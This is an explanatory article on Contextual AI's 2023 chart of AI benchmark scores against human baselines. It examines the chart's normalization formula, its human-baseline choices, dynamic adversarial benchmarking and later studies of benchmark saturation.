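# "Plotting Progress in AI": Contextual AI's 2023 chart of AI benchmark scores against human performance

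## Where the 2023 chart came from

*Plotting Progress in AI* is a short 2023 blog post with charts of how quickly AI systems have caught up with people on standard tests. Douwe Kiela, Tristan Thrush, Kawin Ethayarajh and Amanpreet Singh wrote it for Contextual AI, a company that sells language-model products to businesses. The page is undated, but the file name of its lead image contains a time stamp for 31 July 2023, so the post probably appeared on or near that day. The four argued that AI was improving relentlessly while researchers' ability to measure it had "never been worse", and they blamed the tests. Their charts updated a 2021 chart that had illustrated the same point.

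A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MNIST, a simple benchmark, consists of images of handwritten digits, and a system's score is the share it reads correctly. The people who build a benchmark often test humans on it too. The humans' score, called the human baseline, is used to represent human performance on that benchmark, although it only describes the particular people tested and the conditions they were tested under. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score too high for it to separate them. That can mean scores close to the maximum or scores close to the human baseline. The post and the 2021 work behind it use the second meaning.

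### The 2021 figure

The older chart opened *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a website for testing language models. It plotted scores over time on six benchmarks: MNIST, Switchboard (transcribing telephone calls), ImageNet (labelling photographs), two versions of SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) and GLUE (a bundle of language tasks). Every line began at minus one, which stood for the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and crossed zero at the human baseline. Kiela and colleagues wrote that models had once needed decades to pass human scores but now routinely did so within a few years.

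The claim that AI was reaching human performance on new benchmarks faster than on older ones predates the chart. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues, with Kiela as last author, estimated that this took around 15 years for MNIST and seven for ImageNet. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), which announced the website's launch, gave about 18 years for MNIST, six for ImageNet and one for GLUE. The exact figures are therefore rough, but GLUE clearly proved easier than its makers had expected, since they had described it as beyond the reach of 2018 methods.

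Kiela and colleagues wrote that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples and performed poorly in real use. They concluded that the benchmarks must be poor stand-ins for the abilities researchers cared about, and did not take such a figure as evidence that machines now handled language as well as people do. In a 2022 talk, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela described the choice as either "we are done" or "we have a measurement problem".

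Much of the measurement problem comes from shortcuts. In natural language inference, a system gets a passage and a statement and must decide whether the passage makes the statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple classifier that sees only the statement gets 67% on SNLI, a well-known benchmark for this task, where guessing would get about 33%. The classifier could do this because the people who wrote the statements had left clues in their wording. Meta AI gave another example, from questions about pictures. When a question begins with "how many", the answer is frequently "2", and a model can learn this without relying much on the picture.

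The chart's makers had built an alternative to static benchmarks, whose questions never change after release. Kiela, Thrush and Singh had worked on that alternative, Dynabench, at Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta. Ethayarajh was not on the Dynabench paper but co-wrote Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021), which presented its system for judging models on more than accuracy as a major addition to the platform. They all had good reason to show static benchmarks becoming less useful, which explains why the chart exists but doesn't make its scores wrong.

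### How dynamic benchmarking works

Their alternative was a dynamic benchmark, one to which people keep adding questions that current models get wrong. Nie and colleagues had worked out the procedure for natural language inference before Dynabench existed:

1. A writer gets a passage and a target label, say "entailment", and writes a statement that fits the label but that the current model will misjudge. The model answers at once, and the writer sees how probable it rated each label. If the model gets it right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
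2. Other people check every statement that fooled the model. If two of them agree with the writer, the example stands. If they split, a third breaks the tie, and the researchers throw out whatever remains in dispute.
3. The researchers build a test set purely from confirmed failures. They add the rest of the material to the training data, including the attempts that didn't fool the model, and train a stronger model.
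4. The stronger model becomes the target, and a new round begins.

For a passage about the assassination of a Mexican journalist, the writer offered the statement that another individual "laid waste to" the man. The statement is true given the passage, but the model answered "neutral", apparently because it misinterpreted the idiom. Examples like this made the test hard. RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, scored 92.6% on SNLI after training on inference data that included all three rounds. On the new test sets, it scored 73.8% in round one, 48.9% in round two and 44.4% in round three.

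Dynabench moved this procedure to a public website and applied it to four tasks. Meta AI compared it to an oral exam, which can expose a student who has only memorised facts. For each task, Kiela and colleagues reported a validated error rate, which is the number of model mistakes that human checkers confirmed divided by the number of examples. The rate was 33.24% for natural language inference, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral) and 43.90% for hate speech detection. They took these results as clear proof that language processing was "far from solved".

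These are failure rates against people who were trying to make the models fail, and an ordinary user would see far fewer failures. Kiela and colleagues noted that the four rates don't compare well with each other because the target models and writing interfaces differed. The inference figure is also odd, because nearly all of its 170,294 examples come from the three rounds of the 2019 project, for which Nie and colleagues reported a verified error rate of 9.52%. Presumably the two papers count attempts differently, but a threefold gap on almost the same data is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

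Kiela and colleagues conceded to their critics that examples written to fool a machine are not natural language, and that a test made of them may measure something that rarely comes up. They called this "a real risk". Question-answering models trained only on trick questions had become worse at normal ones. Models trained on a mixture did fine on both, so they advised mixing the two kinds of data in training and in testing.

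Adversarial data is also more expensive to collect. A validated example cost roughly $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for its successor MultiNLI, against about $1.00 for the adversarial set, and the price should rise as models get harder to fool. The researchers replied that a test that lasts longer may be cheaper in the end, though they acknowledged that this was a bet. By 2022, Kiela reported that the cost fell to about that of ordinary data collection when a second model suggested trick questions to the writers.

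Kiela and colleagues' reply on comparability is less convincing. If the questions keep changing, scores from different years are hard to compare. They answered that researchers already accept this in the yearly machine translation contests, where nobody compares a 2016 score with one from 2014, and they suggested testing every model on all past rounds as well as on good static sets. That works for ranking today's models, but a chart of progress over time needs a fixed test, so the figure they used to argue for dynamic benchmarks had to be based on static ones.

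### The 2023 update

People kept using the figure anyway. Contextual AI cited a 2022 article in *Science* as one example, and called the plot "hopelessly outdated" and its datasets "almost prehistoric". Nothing on it was newer than 2018. Since then, models had reached human-level scores on SuperGLUE even faster than on GLUE, which it was supposed to outlast, and researchers had responded with much harder tests. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, had also led researchers to train models on each task less often and increasingly use few-shot evaluation, in which the model sees only a few worked examples in its prompt. Stanford University's AI institute had already made a similar complaint in April, under the headline *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023).

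The update added six language-model benchmarks to the original six. Three of the new ones (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval) appear in the plots but not in the text. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), which reuses the numbers, covers all twelve benchmarks and describes what each one tests.

| Benchmark | Year introduced | What it tests | On the chart since |
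|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | Transcribing telephone conversations | 2021 |
| MNIST | 1998 | Reading handwritten digits | 2021 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Naming the object in a photograph | 2021 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 2021 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | The same, with some questions the passage cannot answer | 2021 |
| GLUE | 2018 | A bundle of language tasks, including sentiment and inference | 2021 |
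| SuperGLUE | 2019 | A harder bundle of language tasks | 2023 |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | Picking the sensible continuation of a described scene | 2023 |
| MMLU | 2020 | Multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects | 2023 |
| GSM8K | 2021 | Grade-school mathematics word problems | 2023 |
| HumanEval | 2021 | Writing short computer programs | 2023 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | Reasoning tasks on which earlier models did worse than people | 2023 |

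Switchboard is older than its line on the chart, because the data only start in 1998.

### What became of the dynamic tests

None of the twelve benchmarks is dynamic, but Contextual AI gave an update on dynamic benchmarks in the text. It wrote that Dynabench was "still going strong" and that its adversarial datasets "remain far from solved".

Meta gave Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for hardware speed tests, in 2022, and Facebook Research's code page for the platform now directs developers there. In an undated announcement, MLCommons reported over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 contributed examples, though it also dated the launch to 2018, two years too early. It planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a set of challenges about dataset quality, whereas the original idea was for people to try to fool a model. There is little evidence of later activity.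 MLCommons' code-hosting page lists an update to Dynabench on 25 July 2025, but several of its other projects show the same date, so this may have been routine maintenance.

The claim that the datasets are still unsolved is easier to check, at least in part. On the third and hardest round of Adversarial NLI, the best score Nie and colleagues reported in 2019 was 48.3%, from a language model called XLNet, followed by RoBERTa's 44.4%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that all the smaller versions of the model did no better than guessing and that the full version showed "signs of life" on that round. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), which Thrush and Kiela worked on, still treated the dataset as a guide to what models lacked. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six open models,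 the largest of them Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the best model scored nearly 70%. The post's statement was therefore fair in 2023 and still looked fair at the end of 2024.

Scores from 2026 exist only for small models. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) got at most 66.8 out of 100 on the third round, using Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The same model scored 68.5 on "Beat the AI", the set that became Dynabench's first round of question answering. Both numbers are F1 scores, which are not quite the same as the share of correct answers. Boufouss and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to do the task from diagrams of the facts instead of the text. It still roughly matched RoBERTa's 2019 scores on rounds two and three, and a version that read the text did clearly better.

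We can infer little about the best systems of 2026 from a small open model that gets about two thirds right, because those systems are much stronger and may well have solved these sets. The big laboratories make this hard to check. Madaan and colleagues noted that among the papers announcing large language models, only GPT-3's had reported a score on an inference benchmark.

Adversarial NLI is also a somewhat ironic test case because its three rounds have not changed since 2019, so it is now a static benchmark, though an unusually durable one. When Meta AI promised that dynamic benchmarking "cannot saturate", it meant the process, which continues only while someone writes new questions. AI models increasingly write these questions. *StressEval* (2026) describes a dynamic benchmark that starts from the failures of existing models and has OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write the questions. On its hardest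 text section, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.8%, and most of the other commercial models scored around 10%.

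## How the scores were put on one scale

Raw benchmark scores don't belong on a common axis. A system that reads 90% of handwritten digits correctly is a poor one, while 90% on MMLU's academic questions is about what its makers expected of experts. Contextual AI therefore put every result through the same formula:

normalized score = (X − Human) / |StartingPoint − Human|

X is the result to be plotted, and StartingPoint is the best AI score from the benchmark's own paper. As on the 2021 chart, that score is normally set to −1 and the human baseline to 0, so a system that has closed half the gap between them gets −0.5. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the gap, so the denominator is never negative and a positive result always means that the system beat the human baseline.

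### A worked example

HellaSwag, the scene-continuation test, has the cleanest inputs. The best model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues tested in *HellaSwag* (2019) was BERT-Large, a Google language model, with 47.3%. Their human baseline was 95.6%. Four years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave 95.3% for GPT-4. So:

(95.3 − 95.6) / |47.3 − 95.6| = −0.3 / 48.3 ≈ −0.006

One model's score is indistinguishable from human performance on the chart. The best earlier result that OpenAI listed, 85.6%, converts to about −0.21 on its scale, so the newer model closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

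The starting point for HellaSwag is the score of BERT-Large, the model its questions were chosen to be hard for. Zellers and colleagues had a language model write wrong endings, trained BERT-Large to spot them, replaced the ones it spotted easily, and repeated this until its accuracy stopped falling. BERT-Large was still the best of the models they tried.

The human baseline is also high partly because of how the questions were selected. On the questions drawn from video captions, people at first got only 60% right, because many of the machine-written endings were plausible. Zellers and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the endings, replaced the wrong ones that seemed realistic, and kept the scenes on which workers agreed most. The human score on these questions rose to 94%. The filtering was sensible because a question should have only one good answer, but it also removed the cases that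 people found hard. The 95.6% baseline is based on the majority vote of five crowdworkers on each question, which cancels out many individual slips, so a typical person would score lower.

Contextual AI found most of the results used for X through Papers with Code, a website that gathered published scores into leaderboards. Those scores come from different teams with different methods. On HellaSwag, for example, BERT-Large was trained on the benchmark's training questions, whereas GPT-4 was given ten worked examples in its prompt. On HumanEval, the programming benchmark, OpenAI listed 48.1% for GPT-3.5 alone and 65.8% for GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a method that generates test cases to choose among candidate programs. Contextual AI acknowledged that "tiny changes in simple evaluation metrics" can produce very different results.

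### Why equal distances are not equal gains

One unit on the chart is the gap between a benchmark's first baseline and the human score. On HellaSwag that gap is 48.3 percentage points, so a gain of one point moves the line up by about 0.02. The same gain moves the line much further on a benchmark whose first baseline was already close to the human score.

A stronger first baseline makes later gains look larger on this scale. HellaSwag's predecessor, SWAG, shows this, although it isn't on the chart. Humans scored 88% on SWAG, and the best model at its release in 2018 scored about 59%, which would make the unit 29 points. BERT reached roughly 86% soon afterwards. If SWAG had been published a little later, with BERT among its baselines, the unit would have been about two points, even with the same questions and the same human score. A one-point improvement would then have covered half the distance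 from minus one to zero.

The starting point does not affect when a line crosses zero, which depends only on the result and the human baseline. The chart is therefore a better guide to when AI systems reached a given human score than to how fast they improved, and two lines with the same slope may represent very different amounts of improvement.

The formula also behaves strangely if the first baseline already beats the humans. The starting point is then plus one instead of minus one, so the line begins above human performance. This happens on MMLU with one of the two human scores its makers published. If the baseline and human scores are equal, the formula divides by zero and there is no line.

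Benchmarks where lower numbers are better pose another problem. Speech researchers, for example, usually report the share of words a system gets wrong. Suppose humans make 6% errors, the first system 20%, and a later one 8%. The formula then gives plus one for the first system and about plus 0.14 for the later one, so progress appears as a line falling towards zero from above. Reversing the sign, or converting the errors into accuracies of 94%, 80% and 92%, corrects this by giving minus one and about minus 0.14. Contextual AI doesn't mention this step when it explains its method, but it must have taken it wherever it used error rates, or the older lines would be upside down.

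On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, and researchers often rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero. This would not change the chart, because adding a constant to all three inputs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes the top and bottom of the fraction in proportion.

### How much depends on the human number

Contextual AI did not list the human scores it used. Anyone with the starting point and one result's raw and normalized scores could solve the formula for the human baseline, but Our World in Data flags its copy of the normalized values as data it may not redistribute. For most of the newer benchmarks, the human baseline therefore has to be inferred, and there is usually more than one candidate.

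**MMLU.** *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gave two human figures. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, without giving the test to a group of experts. They used the 95th-percentile score of real candidates on the exams that supplied the questions, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made "an educated guess" where they had no such data. The estimate therefore describes a composite of very good candidates in 57 subjects, which probably doesn't correspond to any living person.

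The best model in the MMLU paper, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%. That becomes minus one on the chart's scale, as intended, if the human baseline is the experts' score, but plus one if it is the crowdworkers', which would have made UnifiedQA's result "superhuman" when MMLU was released. Contextual AI presented the newer benchmarks as approaching saturation, so it almost certainly used the experts' score.

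**BIG-Bench Hard.** This benchmark consists of 23 tasks from a much larger collection. Suzgun and colleagues, who made it, left out every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), their paper on the benchmark, gives scores of 67.7% for the average rater and 94.4% for the best. A system that scores 80% is therefore superhuman when compared with the average rater, but not when compared with the best.

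The choice between the average and the best rater also matters from the start on BIG-Bench Hard. Models scored below the average rater when they answered directly. When Suzgun and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, Codex, OpenAI's programming model, averaged 73.9%, which beats the average rater. Contextual AI singled out BIG-Bench Hard as the one benchmark where models still lagged clearly behind people, which makes sense only if it used the best rater or something close. GPT-4's reported results can't help settle this, because OpenAI left out BIG-bench, the larger collection, after finding parts of it in the model's training data.

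OpenAI announced **GSM8K**, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in *Solving Math Word Problems* (2021). It reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60% on a test drawn from the set, and that its own system had scored 55% on the same problems. The children's score works badly as the chart's zero because it is only five points above the system's, which puts GPT-4's 92.0% at plus 6.4, far off the top of the page. With a perfect score as the human baseline, GPT-4 is at minus 0.18.

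Contextual AI apparently set a high human baseline for GSM8K. Visual Capitalist's *AI vs. Humans* (2024), which draws on the same data, lists no year in which AI matched people on that benchmark. If the data include GPT-4's score of 92%, the human baseline must be higher than that. GPT-4's score needs a caveat because OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set, though not its test questions, in the model's training data.

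**HumanEval** has no human score to choose from. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced the benchmark and tested only models on it. Visual Capitalist again lists no human match, so Contextual AI must have used a value above the systems' scores. My best guess is 100%, because people wrote the problems along with working solutions, but that is the maximum possible score, not a measured one.

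The table shows GPT-4's position under each choice. Its starting point for HumanEval is the 28.8% that Chen and colleagues reported for Codex with one attempt per problem. Starting from the 37.7% that a specially trained version of Codex scored would put GPT-4 at −0.53.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Human baseline | GPT-4 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.3% | 95.6% (majority vote of five crowdworkers) | 95.3% | −0.006 |
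| MMLU | 48.9% | 89.8% (estimated experts) | 86.4% | −0.08 |
| MMLU | 48.9% | 34.5% (crowdworkers) | 86.4% | +3.6 |
| GSM8K | 55% | 100% (perfect score) | 92.0% | −0.18 |
| GSM8K | 55% | 60% (children aged 9 to 12) | 92.0% | +6.4 |
| HumanEval | 28.8% | 100% (assumed) | 67.0% | −0.46 |

The human baselines Contextual AI seems to have chosen are reasonable and mostly cautious, because a higher baseline delays the date at which a line reaches zero. But they are inconsistent: zero is the score from a vote among crowdworkers on one line, the score of a hypothetical panel of top exam candidates on another, and perhaps a perfect score on a third. A reader who sees two lines meet at zero would naturally assume that both systems had caught up with the same sort of person.

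### Research on human baselines

The human scores for the older benchmarks have similar problems. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi and colleagues critically reviewed how SuperGLUE and SQuAD were built and scored. They found that people and systems were often not compared on equal terms. On SuperGLUE, people had typically answered a small sample of the questions, while the systems answered the full test. Some of the official answers were wrong, which can penalise a careful person and reward a system that has learned the same mistakes from the training data. The benchmarks' makers also often did not report basic facts about the people, such as how they were recruited and what they were paid. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman performance on these tests were not well grounded.

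That doesn't show that the systems were worse than people, because a flawed human baseline can be too high as well as too low. Language models have also improved enormously since. But a lead of a point or two over a baseline measured this way is weak evidence that a system outperformed people, and the year in which a line crosses zero often depends on a lead that small.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues drew on measurement research to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 baselines from published evaluations of AI models and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between humans and AI.

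The remedy they propose, better data collection, is expensive. Experts cost far more than crowdworkers, and a benchmark with 57 subjects needs many kinds of expert. This helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their expert score, and why the makers of new benchmarks keep resorting to small samples.

### A common scale of difficulty

A different approach does without the starting point. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and Google DeepMind estimated the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. The method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

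score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of one, a model one unit stronger should score 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

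This fixes the problem of the arbitrary unit. A weak first baseline no longer stretches the scale, because it is only one data point among many. The method also gives more weight to gains near the top. On Contextual AI's scale, going from 88% to 95% counts for less than a third as much as going from 50% to 73%. On the S-curve the two steps are equal, which fits the common experience that the last few questions on a test are the hardest. Epoch AI maintains an index based on the method, and its data include HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, SuperGLUE and Adversarial NLI.

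The steps are equal because of the assumed curve, and a different curve would space the models differently. The researchers also assumed that a single number can describe a model's ability. They did this mainly to see whether the simplest version would give informative results, and they reported that its rankings agreed with expert opinion.

The original method did not include people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added them in 2026 by treating groups of humans as if they were models and entering their published benchmark scores. On this scale, the "Average Human" scored 0.55, the "Skilled Generalist" 1.54 and the "Domain Expert" 2.54, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "Top Performer" scored 4.53, well above the 2.81 of GPT-5, the strongest model in the database the lab used. This is a clear improvement on a single zero line because it shows which groups of humans a model has passed.

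When the lab used all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above the experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI, and the method treated their high scores as a sign of great ability. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests and scored lower. The lab removed eight common-sense benchmarks to restore the expected order, and later moved to a version with four separate skills. A single scale can't show when a model is better than a specialist at chemistry questions but worse than a child at a visual puzzle.

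The human data also remain sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. The Domain Expert's position is based on three scores. Two are from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which different groups of experts got 81.2% and 69.7%. The third is the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for MMLU.

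## What the plots showed, and whether benchmarks fall ever faster

Contextual AI published two new plots. The first covered only language-model benchmarks. The second laid those lines over the 2021 figure so readers could compare them with MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet.

"Plotting Progress in AI" reports that models saturated GLUE within a year and SuperGLUE "even faster", and were nearing saturation on the harder benchmarks that followed. HellaSwag was "basically solved", and models remained well below human performance only on BIG-Bench Hard. The post concludes from the overlaid plot that the rate at which new benchmarks were solved was still "significantly different" from the rate "before the AI revolution".

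However, the post says the newer curves are slightly less steep because researchers had begun to test models few-shot. SuperGLUE shows how large this effect can be. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported that Google's T5 model scored 88.9 after training on the benchmark's tasks. The human score was 89.8, so T5 sits at −0.05 on the chart's scale. GPT-3, released the next year, was given only 32 worked examples per task and scored 71.8, according to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021). That puts it at −0.98, almost exactly where the line began.

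The post's main claim is therefore a comparison of before and after. Two of its authors had made a stronger claim a year earlier. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Dynabench's software with Kiela as last author, said that benchmarks had been "saturating with increasing speed". It put the time to saturation at several years for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet, and about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE.

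### When models reached the human scores

| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline reached | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | October 2016 (disputed) | 24 years |
| MNIST | 1998 | 2012 (nearly) or 2018 | 14 to 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | February 2015 | about 6 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2018 | about 2 years |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 2018 or 2019 | about a year or less |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 6 June 2019 | about 14 months |
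| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 30 December 2020 to 6 January 2021 | about 20 months |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 2023 (level, not above) | about 4 years |
| MMLU | 2020 | December 2023 | about 3 years |

The older dates are uncertain. For Switchboard, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system got 5.8% of words wrong, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM researchers then ran their own test of human transcribers and concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that no system had reached parity yet. The Switchboard test recordings also come from a 2000 evaluation, and counting from then would cut the interval to 16 years.

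*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) described its system as the first to achieve "near-human performance" on MNIST. Visual Capitalist gives 2018 as the year AI reached human performance on the benchmark. The human error rate was itself uncertain. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) put it at about 0.2% but noted that nobody had measured it on the whole test set.

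ImageNet is a clearer case. A system gets an image wrong if the correct label is not among its five best guesses. *Deep Image* (2015) gives the human error rate as 5.1%, and the system in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) had an error rate of 4.94%.

Visual Capitalist gives 2018 for both versions of SQuAD, but that looks too early for the second. BERT only appeared in late 2018, and Nangia and Bowman wrote that models built on it had come "extremely close" to people on SQuAD 2.0 (*GLUE Human Baseline*, a copy of their paper on human performance).

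Sources disagree on when models passed the human score on **GLUE**. The post says "within a year", a phrase Kiela and colleagues had used in 2021, while Visual Capitalist says 2020. Both are wrong, though the post is closer. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark in April 2018. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put the human score at 87.1 and the best model at 83.9 as of 24 May 2019. Microsoft reported 87.6 thirteen days later, more than a year after the benchmark's release. Visual Capitalist's later date probably reflects a gap in the Papers with Code data.

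Passing the human score on GLUE also depended heavily on one of the benchmark's nine tasks, in which a system must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Earlier models had done no better on it than always giving the most common answer, which scores 65.1. Microsoft found a new method that scored 89.0. GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, so this improvement added about 2.7 points to Microsoft's average. Without it, Microsoft would have scored roughly 84.9, below the human score.

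**SuperGLUE** lasted longer than GLUE. Amanpreet Singh, one of the post's four authors, helped build both benchmarks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported a best model score of 71.5 in May 2019. A Facebook model reached 84.6 in under three months, and T5 reached 88.9 less than three months after that, but the last 0.9 points to human performance took more than a year.

VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* named the first two models to score above the SuperGLUE human baseline of 89.8. According to Endicott's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Google's model scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and Microsoft's scored 90.3 a day later. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* (Barnett, 2020), resolved to an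 earlier date, 30 December 2020. Forecasters had expected March 2021. Whichever date is right, the interval for SuperGLUE is about 20 months, compared with 14 for GLUE.

"Even faster" is defensible only if saturation means getting close to human performance. T5 stood at −0.05 on SuperGLUE after five months, while the best GLUE model stood at about −0.19 after thirteen. But on the usual reading of the chart, in which a benchmark falls when its line crosses zero, the intervals stop shrinking around 2018 and then get longer. HellaSwag came out in the same year as SuperGLUE but didn't fall until GPT-4. No model passed the experts' estimated 89.8% on MMLU until December 2023, when Google announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using a method that sampled 32 answers per question. With the ordinary five-example prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which was lower than GPT-4.

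### Why a shorter interval need not mean faster progress

Most of the shrinking happens in the first three rows of the table, and a single change in method can explain it. Switchboard, MNIST and ImageNet came out over a span of 17 years, but models matched or nearly matched people on all three between 2012 and 2016. Deep neural networks had become practical by then, partly because graphics cards made training them much faster. Xiong and colleagues noted that the basic structures of their networks had been known for a long time but had only recently come to dominate speech recognition. If a new method solves several old problems at about the same time, a benchmark released ten years later than another will have an interval about ten years shorter, even if progress on both was equally fast once the method arrived.

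Unsolved benchmarks create a bias in the same direction. By July 2023, models could have taken at most two years to match humans on a benchmark from 2021, if they had matched them at all, but up to 25 years on one from 1998. A list of only the solved benchmarks will therefore tend to show the newer ones falling faster, whatever the real trend. Contextual AI did plot lines that had not reached zero, so this bias affects summaries of the chart more than the chart itself.

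The benchmarks also started at different distances from human performance. At release, the best model was about 17 points below the human score on GLUE, 18 on SuperGLUE and 48 on HellaSwag. SuperGLUE's makers ran BERT on candidate tasks and dropped those that were too easy for it, a milder version of HellaSwag's filtering. Unsurprisingly, HellaSwag lasted longest of the three. A benchmark's lifespan depends on how hard its makers tried to make it for existing models, as well as on how fast the models improved.

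Finally, the plotted benchmarks all became famous. Big laboratories are drawn to famous benchmarks, while an obscure one can go unsolved for years because nobody is working on it. The twelve lines are therefore a poor guide to what happens to a typical benchmark. But fame alone doesn't explain the shrinking intervals, since MNIST and ImageNet were famous too.

### What larger studies found

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, looked at 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, all taken from Papers with Code. Only about half had results from three or more different times. For a closer look, the researchers kept 1,079 record curves that had at least five entries over at least a year, and used a clustering program to sort them by shape:

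- 460 rose fairly steadily.
- 378 came close to their highest value early and then barely moved.
- 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

"Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence" concluded that gains on particular tasks usually follow no clear pattern and are prone to sudden bursts. It also found that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, especially in recent years, which gives some support to the claim that benchmarks fall ever faster. But a flat curve in its data can mean that models reached the maximum score, that the technology stalled or that researchers lost interest. The curves can't distinguish these cases because each was measured against its own last result instead of a human score. The paper also estimated that Papers with Code had captured only about a third of record results.

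The most recent systematic study is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. It covers 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that major AI developers use in their own reports. The researchers dropped the human baseline altogether and asked whether the top five models still differ by more than chance. Their index is:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

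An index near 1 means that the top models are indistinguishable on the benchmark. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, but age had a consistent effect in a model that also accounted for other factors.

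Many new benchmarks are already saturated, which fits the idea that benchmarks now saturate quickly. But this doesn't show acceleration, because we would need to know how many older benchmarks were saturated at the same age. The count of 29 also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated it as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model gets 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 2,500 questions. Treating these as 50 questions gives an index of 0.90 ("very high" saturation), while using all 2,500 gives 0.006 ("very low"). Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice and found that the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category.

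Neither study measures how fast the models themselves improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does, using four measures that each span many model releases:

- Epoch AI's general capabilities index.
- The "time horizon" calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.
- An index built from several mathematics benchmarks.
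- An index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks.

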